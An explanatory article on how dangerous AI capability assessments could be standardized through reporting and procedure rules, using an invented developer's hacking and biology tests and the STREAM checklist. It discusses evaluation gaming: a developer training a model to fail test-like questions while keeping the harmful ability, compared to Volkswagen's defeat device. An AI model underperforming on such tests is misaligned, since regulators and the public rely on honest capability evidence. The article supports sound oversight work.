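# Standardizing How Dangerous AI Capabilities Are Assessed and Reported Without Prescribing the Tests

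## What does it mean to standardize the procedure but not the test?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Most of this testing concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to do AI research without people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers usually run several evaluations and then analyze the results. An evaluation is a single structured test of a model. A dangerous capability assessment is the whole process of judging whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, from deciding which risks to examine to interpreting the scores.

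AI developers largely design their own assessments of dangerous capabilities. One proposal is a procedural standard, which would standardize how developers conduct and report these assessments but let them choose and design the tasks.

### One assessment, step by step

Suppose that Fernhill, an invented developer, has a new model and wants to know whether it would make break-ins at hospitals easier.

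Fernhill starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause harm with the model, by what steps, and which abilities they would need from it. Its threat model concerns a small criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The gang has some money and ordinary computer skills, but it cannot find new flaws in hospital software, and Fernhill's advisers believe this is what holds such gangs back. That missing skill matters because an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. A state intelligence service already employs people who find software flaws, so the same model would add much less to what it can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)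 notes that two laboratories can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, each in effect "measuring a delta against a different zero".

The next step is to choose the tasks, which come in several kinds. Question sets put written questions to the model and mark its answers. Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift studies measure how much access to a model changes what people can do, usually by giving access to a random half of the participants. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is about these studies.

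The choice of test can determine the result. CSIS describes two biology studies. In one, non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial where 153 participants did laboratory work, access to AI made no significant difference to how many completed its several stages. A developer could report either kind of study under the heading "biology".

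Fernhill chooses a question set because it is cheap. It collects 400 excerpts of program code, each with one known flaw, and asks the model to locate and explain the flaw. A model that can do this may still be unable to break into a hospital's computer systems. Running the test carefully cannot establish its validity, which depends on whether the excerpts measure the ability in the threat model.

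The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Fernhill's staff begin with a plain prompt. They see in the transcripts that the model refused some tasks because they looked like hacking and stopped halfway through others. Neither failure shows that the model lacks the skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, good practice includes keeping a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for such tests, since determined attackers may get around the restrictions on the public one. Fernhill's staff switch to such a version, rewrite the instructions and let the model reason for longer.

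Staff who adjust prompts until the score rises can fit the prompts to those particular questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the EU, therefore recommends three separate sets of items: a handful for a first look, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning, and the rest for the final result. Fernhill holds back 100 of its 400 excerpts and does not look at them while tuning.

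A second AI model scores the answers from Fernhill's model against a key, and human experts check a sample of the scores. On the 100 held-back excerpts, Fernhill's model gets 27 right with the plain prompt and 41 with the tuned setup. If Fernhill had tested only with the plain prompt, it would have understated what its model can do, a problem called under-elicitation.

Neither number means much without a baseline, a comparison point such as the result of human experts or of an earlier model. Fernhill pays twelve professional security testers to attempt the same 100 excerpts, and they average 50. Human experts need elicitation too, just as models do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts with too little time or motivation will produce a baseline that is too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

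Fernhill must also state its uncertainty. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That is the plausible range for its success rate on similar questions, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. The same calculation gives Fernhill's model a range of 19% to 36% with the plain prompt and 32% to 51% with the tuned setup. These ranges account only for chance in which excerpts were included in the test, not for poor elicitation or a test that measures the wrong thing.

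Fernhill wrote down its rule for the conclusion before it saw any scores, a practice known as pre-registration. If the whole range lay below the professionals' average of 50, the result would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. Anything higher would call for more testing, since spotting flaws in short excerpts is easier than attacking a live system, and a good score would prove little on its own. With the plain prompt, the model passes as safe on this point. With the tuned setup the range reaches 51, and Fernhill cannot rule the skill out. Fourteen extra correct answers, all of them due to elicitation, have changed the conclusion. (Twelve people is a small panel, so the 50 has a margin of its own, which Fernhill's rule ignores.)

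The last step is deciding what to do with the assessment results. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, and that tie this decision to the results. Fernhill's framework requires it to run agent tasks and monitor hacking requests before it releases the model widely.

It then describes the model and its safety testing in a model report, which some developers call a system card or model card. Reed (2025) notes in *Comparing recent releases to the STREAM framework* that most developers of the leading models publish such documents. Most outsiders learn about these steps mainly from the model report.

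### Three regimes for the same assessment

A regulator could treat Fernhill's work in three quite different ways.

It could impose a prescribed test, which every developer must run in the same form. A public body would write the code excerpts, the answer key and the instructions, and Fernhill would run them whether or not they suited its concern about hospitals. Somebody would still have to decide how much of the test must be identical. NAAIMES recommends identical marking in every case but is more cautious about identical prompts, because an evaluator learns little about what a model could do from a prompt that works badly on it. Fernhill's model might have scored 27 on a test with one fixed, plain prompt.

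Under a procedural standard, Fernhill can still test its model on its own excerpts, but it has to name the gang and the skill the gang lacks, meet a required level of elicitation, provide a baseline and a range, and report all of this in a common format. A competitor considering the same gang might instead build ten simulated hospital networks and report that its model got into three. Both companies could comply, and a reader could check how each arrived at its figure. But the reader could not directly compare 41 of 100 excerpts with three of ten networks, because the two results have no common unit.

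Careful versions of this idea attach conditions to the freedom to choose tasks. Under the NAAIMES guidance, which is voluntary, evaluators choose the evaluation but should explain in writing what each candidate test measures and how that relates to the evaluation's purpose. Fernhill could still choose code excerpts, but it would have to explain why they bear on hospital break-ins.

With no standard, Fernhill could report only that the model performed below the level of professionals in cyber testing. That would be true, since 41 is less than 50, but a reader would learn nothing about the range, the refusals or the gang. Practice has slowly been moving away from such minimal reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency that closed in March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to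 emerge".

| | Prescribed test | Procedural standard | No standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Built into the test | Developer chooses and must state it | Developer chooses |
| Tasks | Same for everyone | Developer chooses and gives reasons | Developer chooses |
| Elicitation | Same settings or same rules | Required effort, free choice of methods | Developer chooses |
| Baseline and uncertainty | Same for everyone | Required, in a form that suits the tasks | Optional |
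| Score that triggers concern | Regulator can set one for all | Developer sets and explains it | Developer chooses, if it sets one |
| Report | Common score | Common contents | Whatever the developer publishes |

### A duty to report and a duty to test well

The middle column of the table combines two kinds of obligation that people often treat as one. A disclosure duty requires a developer to report how it ran a test, while a conduct duty requires it to run the test to a certain standard.

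Fernhill could meet the disclosure duty without meeting the conduct duty, or the reverse. If it had stopped at the plain prompt and written "27 of 100, one prompt, normal safety restrictions on, no tuning," it would have satisfied a disclosure duty. An expert reader would discount the result, though a hurried one would remember the 27. But the testing would fail any serious conduct duty, because a gang can rewrite a prompt as easily as Fernhill's staff can. If Fernhill had instead done all the tuning and published only its one sentence about professionals, the testing would meet the conduct duty, but the report would fail the disclosure duty because outsiders couldn't tell what testing had been done.

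The EU's code for general-purpose AI contains both duties, in separate places. In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the disclosure duty, in Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers who sign must describe their tasks, scoring and elicitation, compare scores with human baselines where that applies, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must send this report to the EU's AI Office, and it is separate from the model reports that companies publish.

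Measure 3.2 contains the conduct duty, which requires signatories to carry out evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and appropriate to the model and the risk. Its examples of methods include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but it prescribes none of them. An appendix applies the same standard to elicitation. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation methods must minimize under-elicitation and match the capabilities of likely misusers. Fernhill's plain prompt would probably fall short of that, but we can't be certain because deciding what is "state of the art" requires judgment, unlike counting five samples.

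STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological question sets and similar benchmarks, requires only disclosure. They state that it addresses the quality of reporting, not of the underlying evaluations. They write that a model report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to see the flaws. They also warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. They expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. Under such an extension, a full and frank account of Fernhill's untuned run could comply.

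## Why not prescribe the tests, or leave developers entirely free?

Under a procedural standard, nobody can directly compare Fernhill's scores with its competitor's. A regulator could solve that at once by prescribing one test for both companies. It could also decide that nobody yet knows enough about testing to prescribe either procedures or tests, and leave developers alone.

### One test for everyone

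If every developer runs the same test in the same way, their scores can be compared directly, and no developer can pick a test that favors its own model. Fernhill chose its question set because it was cheap, but a less scrupulous company could choose one because it expected its model to do badly. (Developers usually want a low score here, since a high score means the model may be dangerous.) A common test also lets a regulator attach consequences to a score. A rule that any model scoring above 60 needs extra safeguards makes sense only if 60 means the same thing for every model.

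Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for public, standardized government tests. He set up the US government's AI testing center at NIST, and he now wants it to publish a set of evaluations for the most capable models. Federal agencies could then demand results on that set from anyone who sells them AI. NIST has run a similar program for cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating the market for trustworthy ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test the models they volunteer. Taylor objects that the industry would then be measuring itself.

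The US has already taken steps toward a government test for hacking. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Participating developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize a licensing requirement. For chemistry, the company Scale published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026, in partnership with the government's testing center. It should help agencies determine a model's risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

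A regulator that prescribes a test also has to prescribe the setup, because the setup can change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same puzzle environments, depending on the software that connected it to them.

### How fixed tests wear out

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, saturated in little more than a year. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). The record later rose to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and then to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, a new OpenAI model scored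 97.6% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), which works out to one miss in 41 problems.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes can't explain the rise in scores. The best model of July 2025 had solved about three of 48 problems, and even if it had also solved all twelve corrected ones, it would have reached only about 37% on the new version. But for a regulator the errors matter as much as the speed of the rise, because a legal limit tied to the original Tier 4 would have relied on a test in which 19 of 50 problems were faulty.

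Hacking tests have become just as outdated. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, a founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those benchmarks "useless".

One remedy is to start with much harder questions. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) pass on advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming test SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still score zero. The test would then take longer to become too easy, but if every model scores zero, a regulator gets no warning as models approach a dangerous level.

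SWE-bench had other problems too. OpenAI had experts check its tasks and in 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming skill. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best scores had reached 80.9% and were rising very slowly.

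OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular problems or of their human-written fixes, so at least part of the test had leaked into their training data. OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and after a new audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A regulator that had followed OpenAI's advice each time would have had to rewrite its rule twice.

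Access to a test doesn't always raise the score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, though the difference was not statistically significant.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, a leaked answer key raises the score, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is and hurts the developer. A developer that wanted to cheat would instead use its knowledge of the test to lower the score. It could train the model to refuse or fail questions like those on the test, while leaving it able to help with the same attack in other ways.

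Volkswagen did something similar with cars, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning for AI. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car sat on rollers and followed a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that recognized the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure exhaust from some of the cars on ordinary roads, a test that no regulation required.

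The Volkswagen case is a stronger argument against tests whose exact form the manufacturer knows in advance than against prescribed tests in general. The road readings caused a scandal because there was a fixed legal limit to compare them with. European regulators responded by adding a road test with less predictable conditions, not by letting carmakers design their own tests.

A regulator can keep its questions secret. NIST announced a platform in July 2026 that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The classified hacking benchmark is even more secret. But secrecy makes a test's faults harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench because it could read the problems, and few people can read a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*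 (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Even the framework for the voluntary testing was still unpublished in September, a month after the White House finalized it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

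Taylor would rather make the tests public. He answers the worry about evasion by pointing to cryptography, where the algorithms are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is weak because a good cipher stays secure after its design is published, as long as the key is secret, while publishing a question set reveals the part that needs to stay secret. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts a trade-off, since auditors may need private tests to prevent developers from cheating, but the public learns less from them. A regulator could also replace the questions regularly, but then it could not compare this year's scores with last year's unless the two versions shared some tasks.

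### Leaving developers free

Much of this evidence also supports leaving developers free. El Filali and Bedar observe that EU and US regulators insist on evaluation but avoid naming benchmarks or methods. They attribute this to how quickly evaluation changes and how closely it depends on each system's design, which would soon make detailed rules obsolete. There is also a political argument, as Executive Order 14409 opens with a refusal to hold back innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", although it also sets up a government benchmark.

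Developers who choose their own tests can also find things that a common test would miss. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. The flaws were old enough that they might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, and the score fell to 39.0%. Training exposure may not explain the whole drop, since recent flaws could be harder to exploit. OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5% on the original test and 5.5% on the new one, so Astra did moderately better on the first and about seven times as well on the second. During the second test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. If a regulator had prescribed ExploitBench and OpenAI had done no more than the rule required, the second test's results would not have come out.

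But outsiders know about the second test only because OpenAI chose to report it. With no standard, a company could publish whichever of the two numbers suited it. Manheim complains that many AI firms release too little for users and policymakers to understand what they evaluated. McCaslin and colleagues describe claims that a model performs "above human average" with no clear account of which humans it was compared with. They also describe results that cover only models with safety restrictions already on. They compare the risk to Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market.

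Complete freedom also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Fernhill would have had a clean result if it had skipped the extra tuning. A competitor that stopped at the plain prompt would have spent less and looked safer. Without information about elicitation, neither a customer nor a regulator could tell which test was more thorough.

### Free tasks, visible choices

A procedural standard would let a developer replace a test as soon as it saturated, without waiting for a regulator, but the developer would have to account for the new test in its report. McCaslin and colleagues point to medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines list what a report of a clinical trial should contain, while researchers still decide which treatment to test and how. McCaslin and colleagues also expect a clear list of contents to help developers, who write model reports under commercial pressure, work more quickly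 and reliably.

People who favor prescribed tests want some of the same information. Taylor would require AI sellers to tell government buyers which properties they checked, what method they used and how uncertain the results are. These requirements cover procedure and reporting, and they would be useful whoever wrote the test questions.

Supporters of prescribed tests can still object that a developer may disclose its choice of test and still choose badly, and that an official who receives four reports in four different units cannot set a common threshold. Those who would leave developers free can object that a compulsory report invites documentation theater, meaning paperwork that satisfies a standard without improving the assessment it describes.

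### Rules on means, outcomes and management

Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced this choice for decades. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out a widely used classification of rules, based on the stage of a company's work at which government steps in.

Food safety has examples of all three kinds of rule. A rule on means, or technology-based rule, specifies what a company must do, such as cook meat to a certain temperature. A rule on outcomes, or performance-based rule, limits the bacteria in a sample and leaves the method to the company. A rule on planning, or management-based rule, requires the company to work out where its food could become contaminated, choose its own controls, monitor them and keep records. US rules for seafood and meat processors work largely this way.

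Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right choice depends mainly on how much companies differ and how easily government can measure the result. If companies are alike and one method works for all, government can prescribe that method. If government can measure the result at a reasonable cost, it can set a limit on it. Management-based rules suit a field where companies vary and results are hard to measure, because companies there know far more about their own risks than a regulator does.

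A prescribed test is a rule on means, because it fixes how a developer must assess its model. A test with a threshold also resembles a rule on outcomes, because it limits what the model can score without triggering a consequence. A procedural standard is a form of management-based regulation.

The condition about measurement fits AI well. Officials need to know whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, but they cannot measure that directly. They have only test scores, and a score indicates the danger only if the test is valid.

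The condition about differences between companies fits less well here. Only a few developers build the leading models, and a gang that wants to attack a hospital poses much the same threat whichever model it uses. Testing methods change more from year to year than the companies differ from one another. That is still a reason not to write a fixed test into law, but a regulator could also respond by revising its test every few months.

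Coglianese and Lazer also warn that management-based rules tie government and industry closely together, partly because people disagree about what good management is. The EU code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations has the same problem. Such rules have had mixed results in other industries.

Much of the disagreement between the three camps depends on questions of fact:

- How much do developers leave out of their reports when nobody tells them what to include? If they leave out little, a standard would add mostly paperwork.
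- Can officials compare results from different tasks well enough to act on them? If so, prescribed tests lose their main advantage.
- Does a required procedure prevent poor testing, or does it only produce accurate descriptions of poor testing?
- How far can a developer steer the result while following every rule?
- Do required documents remain good evidence of careful work once companies have learned to produce them routinely?
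- Can an outsider repeat an assessment from its documentation and reach the same conclusion?

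## What would such a standard require, item by item?

A rule that developers must report their testing properly is of little use unless it lists what a proper report contains. STREAM, the disclosure standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, provides such a list. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, basing it on a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analyzing companies' test reports. Three of them built on that checklist independently, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

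STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller level, so STREAM can also be used to score model reports. On each criterion, a report earns half a point if it contains everything in the minimum, a full point if it also contains most of the rest, and otherwise nothing. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, depending on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether there is a human baseline. With a human baseline, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test and 23 to an open-ended test graded by a model.

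McCaslin and colleagues think a report must earn full marks on every criterion to give outsiders enough to scrutinize the testing. Only information in the model report counts. If the creators of a public test published a human baseline in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for it unless the model report repeats it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, 2025) applies these criteria to recent model reports.

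### What could the score prove?

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, also tests its model on biology. It gives the model 100 descriptions of laboratory procedures that went wrong and asks for the likely cause of each. The model gets 44% right.

STREAM's first three criteria cover threat relevance. Fernhill must describe its threat model, including the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the abilities the attacker would need from the model. For full credit, it must also explain why the test measures one of those abilities and where the test departs from reality. Readers can then judge whether the test is valid for that threat. For example, questions about failed experiments are much more relevant if the attackers are novices who would get stuck in the laboratory than if they are trained biologists who need a new idea.

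Fernhill must also explain what a score could prove. A test that is easier than the real task can rule a capability out, because a model that fails the test will very probably fail the task, but a test has to be about as hard as the task to rule the capability in. Few tests can do both. STREAM's sample text describes a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but one that scores higher might have it, and the developer has to run further tests to find out.

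For full credit, the developer must name the threshold, justify it, and disclose whether it chose the threshold before or after running the test. Without this information, nobody outside Fernhill can tell whether 44% is reassuring. It would be reassuring if undergraduates score 60% on the same questions, but not if specialists average 40%. A developer that places no weight on a test can say so instead.

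The last criterion in this group requires a sample question with an answer, plus a note on whether the sample is typical. The developer may black out dangerous details as long as the reader can still see how complex the task is.

### Who wrote the questions and marked the answers?

Nine criteria cover how a test is built and graded. Three apply to every test: the number of questions, the answer format and scoring, and the origin of the answer key. A developer that used only part of a test must explain how it chose that part, since picking the hardest questions would lower the score.

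Changes to public tests matter for the same reason. For its o3 model report, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who compared the new score with published multiple-choice scores would draw the wrong conclusion.

If people grade the answers, the developer must describe the graders' qualifications, the instructions they received, and whether they knew if a person or a model had written each answer. The developer must also report how closely the graders agreed. A common measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Low agreement can mean that the instructions were vague or that the questions have no clear answer.

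If a model grades the answers, the developer must name it, describe its instructions, and disclose whether anyone compared its grades with experts' grades. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognized answers from models of their own family and scored them more generously. Overly strict grading is more worrying here, because a grader that rejects a correct answer for using different units makes the tested model look less capable, and therefore safer.

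### How hard did the developer try?

The three elicitation criteria cover which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, and which methods were used to bring out its full ability. The version matters because developers often test an early copy and release a later, more capable one. If Fernhill did that, it must estimate the difference in capability.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both the public version of a model and a version without safety training, because the unrestricted version doesn't always do better on dangerous questions. They point to OpenAI's report on its o1 model, where the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological evaluations. They suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing may also damage its abilities. A developer that tests only the unrestricted version could therefore understate the danger,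 even though that approach appears more cautious.

To meet the minimum on methods, Fernhill must state how it prompted the model, whether the model had tools, and whether it took one answer per question or the best of several. For full credit, it must also explain how staff developed the prompts, what data they used for any extra training, and the limits on computing time. These details matter because the setup can change the score. In STREAM's sample entries, a fictional model scores 47.3% in the standard setup and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts.

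Outsiders can compare a developer's effort with that of a plausible attacker, although they cannot verify that the developer tried hard enough. The sample text allows this comparison by listing 240 person-hours for developing ways around the safeguards. A report that mentions only "custom fine-tuning" lacks the detail needed to make it.

### How precise is 44%?

The performance criteria require the developer to report an average or other suitable statistic, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results under any other conditions it tried. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most useful figures. The average describes typical behavior, and the maximum matters because an attacker may need only one good answer.

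Fernhill's 44% is an estimate, because another 100 questions would have produced a somewhat different score. If the questions are independent of one another, the typical size of that chance error, the standard error, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. For Fernhill this is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 34% to 54%. Because *n* is under a square root, Fernhill would need 400 questions to halve the width.

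The standard error formula fails at extreme scores. If a model gets none of 100 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. But a model with a true success rate of 3% would get zero about one time in twenty, so the result shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. This problem matters more for tests of dangerous tasks than for other tests, because developers hope for scores near zero.

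Related questions make the interval wider. Suppose the 100 questions cover only 20 procedures, with five questions on each. A model that understands a procedure will tend to get all five right, so the fifth question adds little information. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3 and the interval widens to 27%–61%. If the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, Fernhill effectively has a test of 20 questions, and the interval is 22%–66%.

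Repeated runs help much less than they seem to. Models answer with some randomness, so developers often run a whole test several times. Ten runs of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers, and putting 1,000 into the formula gives a precise-looking 41% to 47%. But suppose Fernhill's model always gets 30 questions right, always gets 42 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 28. Ten runs average out the luck on those 28, but they don't measure how the model would do on questions Fernhill didn't ask.

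The variance of a single attempt's score, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.246. Of this, 0.176 comes from differences between questions and 0.070 from chance variation between attempts at the same question. Averaging ten runs divides only the second part by ten, so the standard error is √((0.176 + 0.007) / 100), or 4.3 points, and the correct interval is 36% to 52%. Even a million runs would barely narrow this interval, because more runs don't reduce the first part.

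STREAM lets developers choose how to calculate the uncertainty range for a score, and a developer could follow its sample entry faithfully and still publish a range that is far too narrow for what most readers want to know. The fictional model in that entry averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a range of 42.1% to 52.5%. The runs have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which alone would produce almost exactly this range. If the test had 48 questions, as in another sample entry, a range that also allowed for the choice of questions could run from about 33% to 61%. A better criterion would require developers to state which sources of variation the range includes.

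### Which humans?

A human baseline has its own three criteria. First, the developer must report the number of participants, their qualifications, and how it recruited them. Second, it must give their results with a range. Third, it must state how long they had, what tools they could use, and what motivated them to do well.

In the sample entry, 15 scientists with PhDs average 62%, with a range of 51.7% to 72.3%. That range is twice as wide as the model's, mainly because the group is so small. The average also hides large differences by topic. The microbiologists in the group score 71.2% on questions in one area and 58.3% in another, so a model at 65% would be below "expert level" in the first area and above it in the second.

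A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM accepts that a baseline may be too costly, legally difficult or uninformative, for instance because earlier models already beat the experts. The exception for uninformative baselines may soon cover much of the field, because SecureBio, an independent evaluator that publishes models' scores on its biology tests, reports that the leading models have surpassed its human-expert baselines.

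The obvious substitute is an earlier model, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can keep reporting small changes while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous. A panel of experts can instead agree on what score would worry them, although that threshold would rest on their judgment rather than a demonstration of what the task requires.

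### What would have changed the conclusion?

The last five criteria usually apply once to the whole assessment. Fernhill must state its conclusion about the risk, explain how much each test contributed, and describe what it will do as a result.

The report must then state which results would have changed its conclusion. These falsification conditions expose an assessment that could only have had one outcome. In STREAM's sample, the developer gave British and American government institutes a list of five possible findings before testing began. Any three would have raised the model's risk level. One was that the model would outscore the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and another was that it would improve novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. This pre-registration is meant to stop a developer from moving the threshold after seeing the score.

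STREAM requires developers to disclose whether they pre-registered, but it doesn't require them to pre-register, so a developer that answers "no" can still earn full marks. Developers must also report how many days their staff had to interpret the results before release, and a truthful "two days" complies. McCaslin and colleagues included this criterion because staff at some companies had only hours or days in past releases. Readers who learn that staff had two days can give the conclusion less weight, and a company that has to publish that number may decide to allow more time.

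Users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so the developer must also estimate how far performance could rise over the next three to six months. For a model that anyone can download, the developer must add a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months, since nobody can recall such a model. Finally, the developer must disclose whether its staff disagreed about how to interpret the results and how it handled the dispute.

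### One test, reported badly and well

Fernhill could report its biology test like this:

> We tested the model on an internal benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. It scored 44%, well below expert level. We conclude that it does not significantly increase biological risk.

Under STREAM this would probably earn half a point out of 23, for giving the score. A fuller version needs only about a page:

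| Group | Fernhill's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Attackers: a small group with undergraduate biology and little money. Our advisers think failed experiments stop most such groups. The questions cover ordinary procedures, not dangerous organisms. Rule-out: the whole 95% range is below 40%, the novices' average. No score on this test can rule the skill in. Sample question attached, of average difficulty. |
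| Construction and grading | 100 short-answer questions on 100 different procedures, all used. Two microbiologists wrote the key, and two others checked it. An AI model graded the answers. Experts regraded 100 of them and agreed on 93. Grading instructions attached. |
| Elicitation | Near-final model without refusal training, about as capable as the release version. It could search the scientific literature. Three staff spent two weeks on prompts, using 40 separate practice questions. It refused nothing. Prompts and computing limits attached. |
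| Performance | Average of 10 runs: 44% (95% range 36% to 52%, allowing for the choice of questions and for luck). Best run: 48%. Without literature search: 38%. Release version with all safeguards: 12%, with 71 refusals. |
| Baseline | 15 microbiologists with PhDs from two universities: 58% (50% to 66%). 20 biology graduates from the same universities: 40% (34% to 46%). All had eight hours, the internet but no AI, and a bonus for high scores. |
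| Interpretation | We cannot rule the skill out. We will keep the strongest safeguards on and run a study with human participants. A range wholly below 40% would have changed this. We lodged that rule with a government institute before testing. Staff had nine working days to interpret the results, and one of six thought the rule too strict. Better prompts could add five points within six months. Our next model may match the microbiologists. |

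The longer version contradicts the short one's conclusion, although both contain the same 44% and in both the model did worse than experts. The attackers in Fernhill's threat model aren't experts. The model may be slightly better than biology graduates, and the test cannot show that it would be useless to them.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of these entries could help an attacker, most clearly a full list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. One of the two solutions STREAM offers is redaction, which works well for sample questions because a developer can remove the name of an organism and leave the structure of the task visible.

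The other is attestation, in which the developer withholds a detail from the public but shares it with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer confirms this in the model report, and the independent party adds a statement about what it saw. The developer then loses no marks for the omission. Readers have to trust the independent party's judgment, and STREAM's criteria do not cover that party's expertise, fees or ties to the developer.

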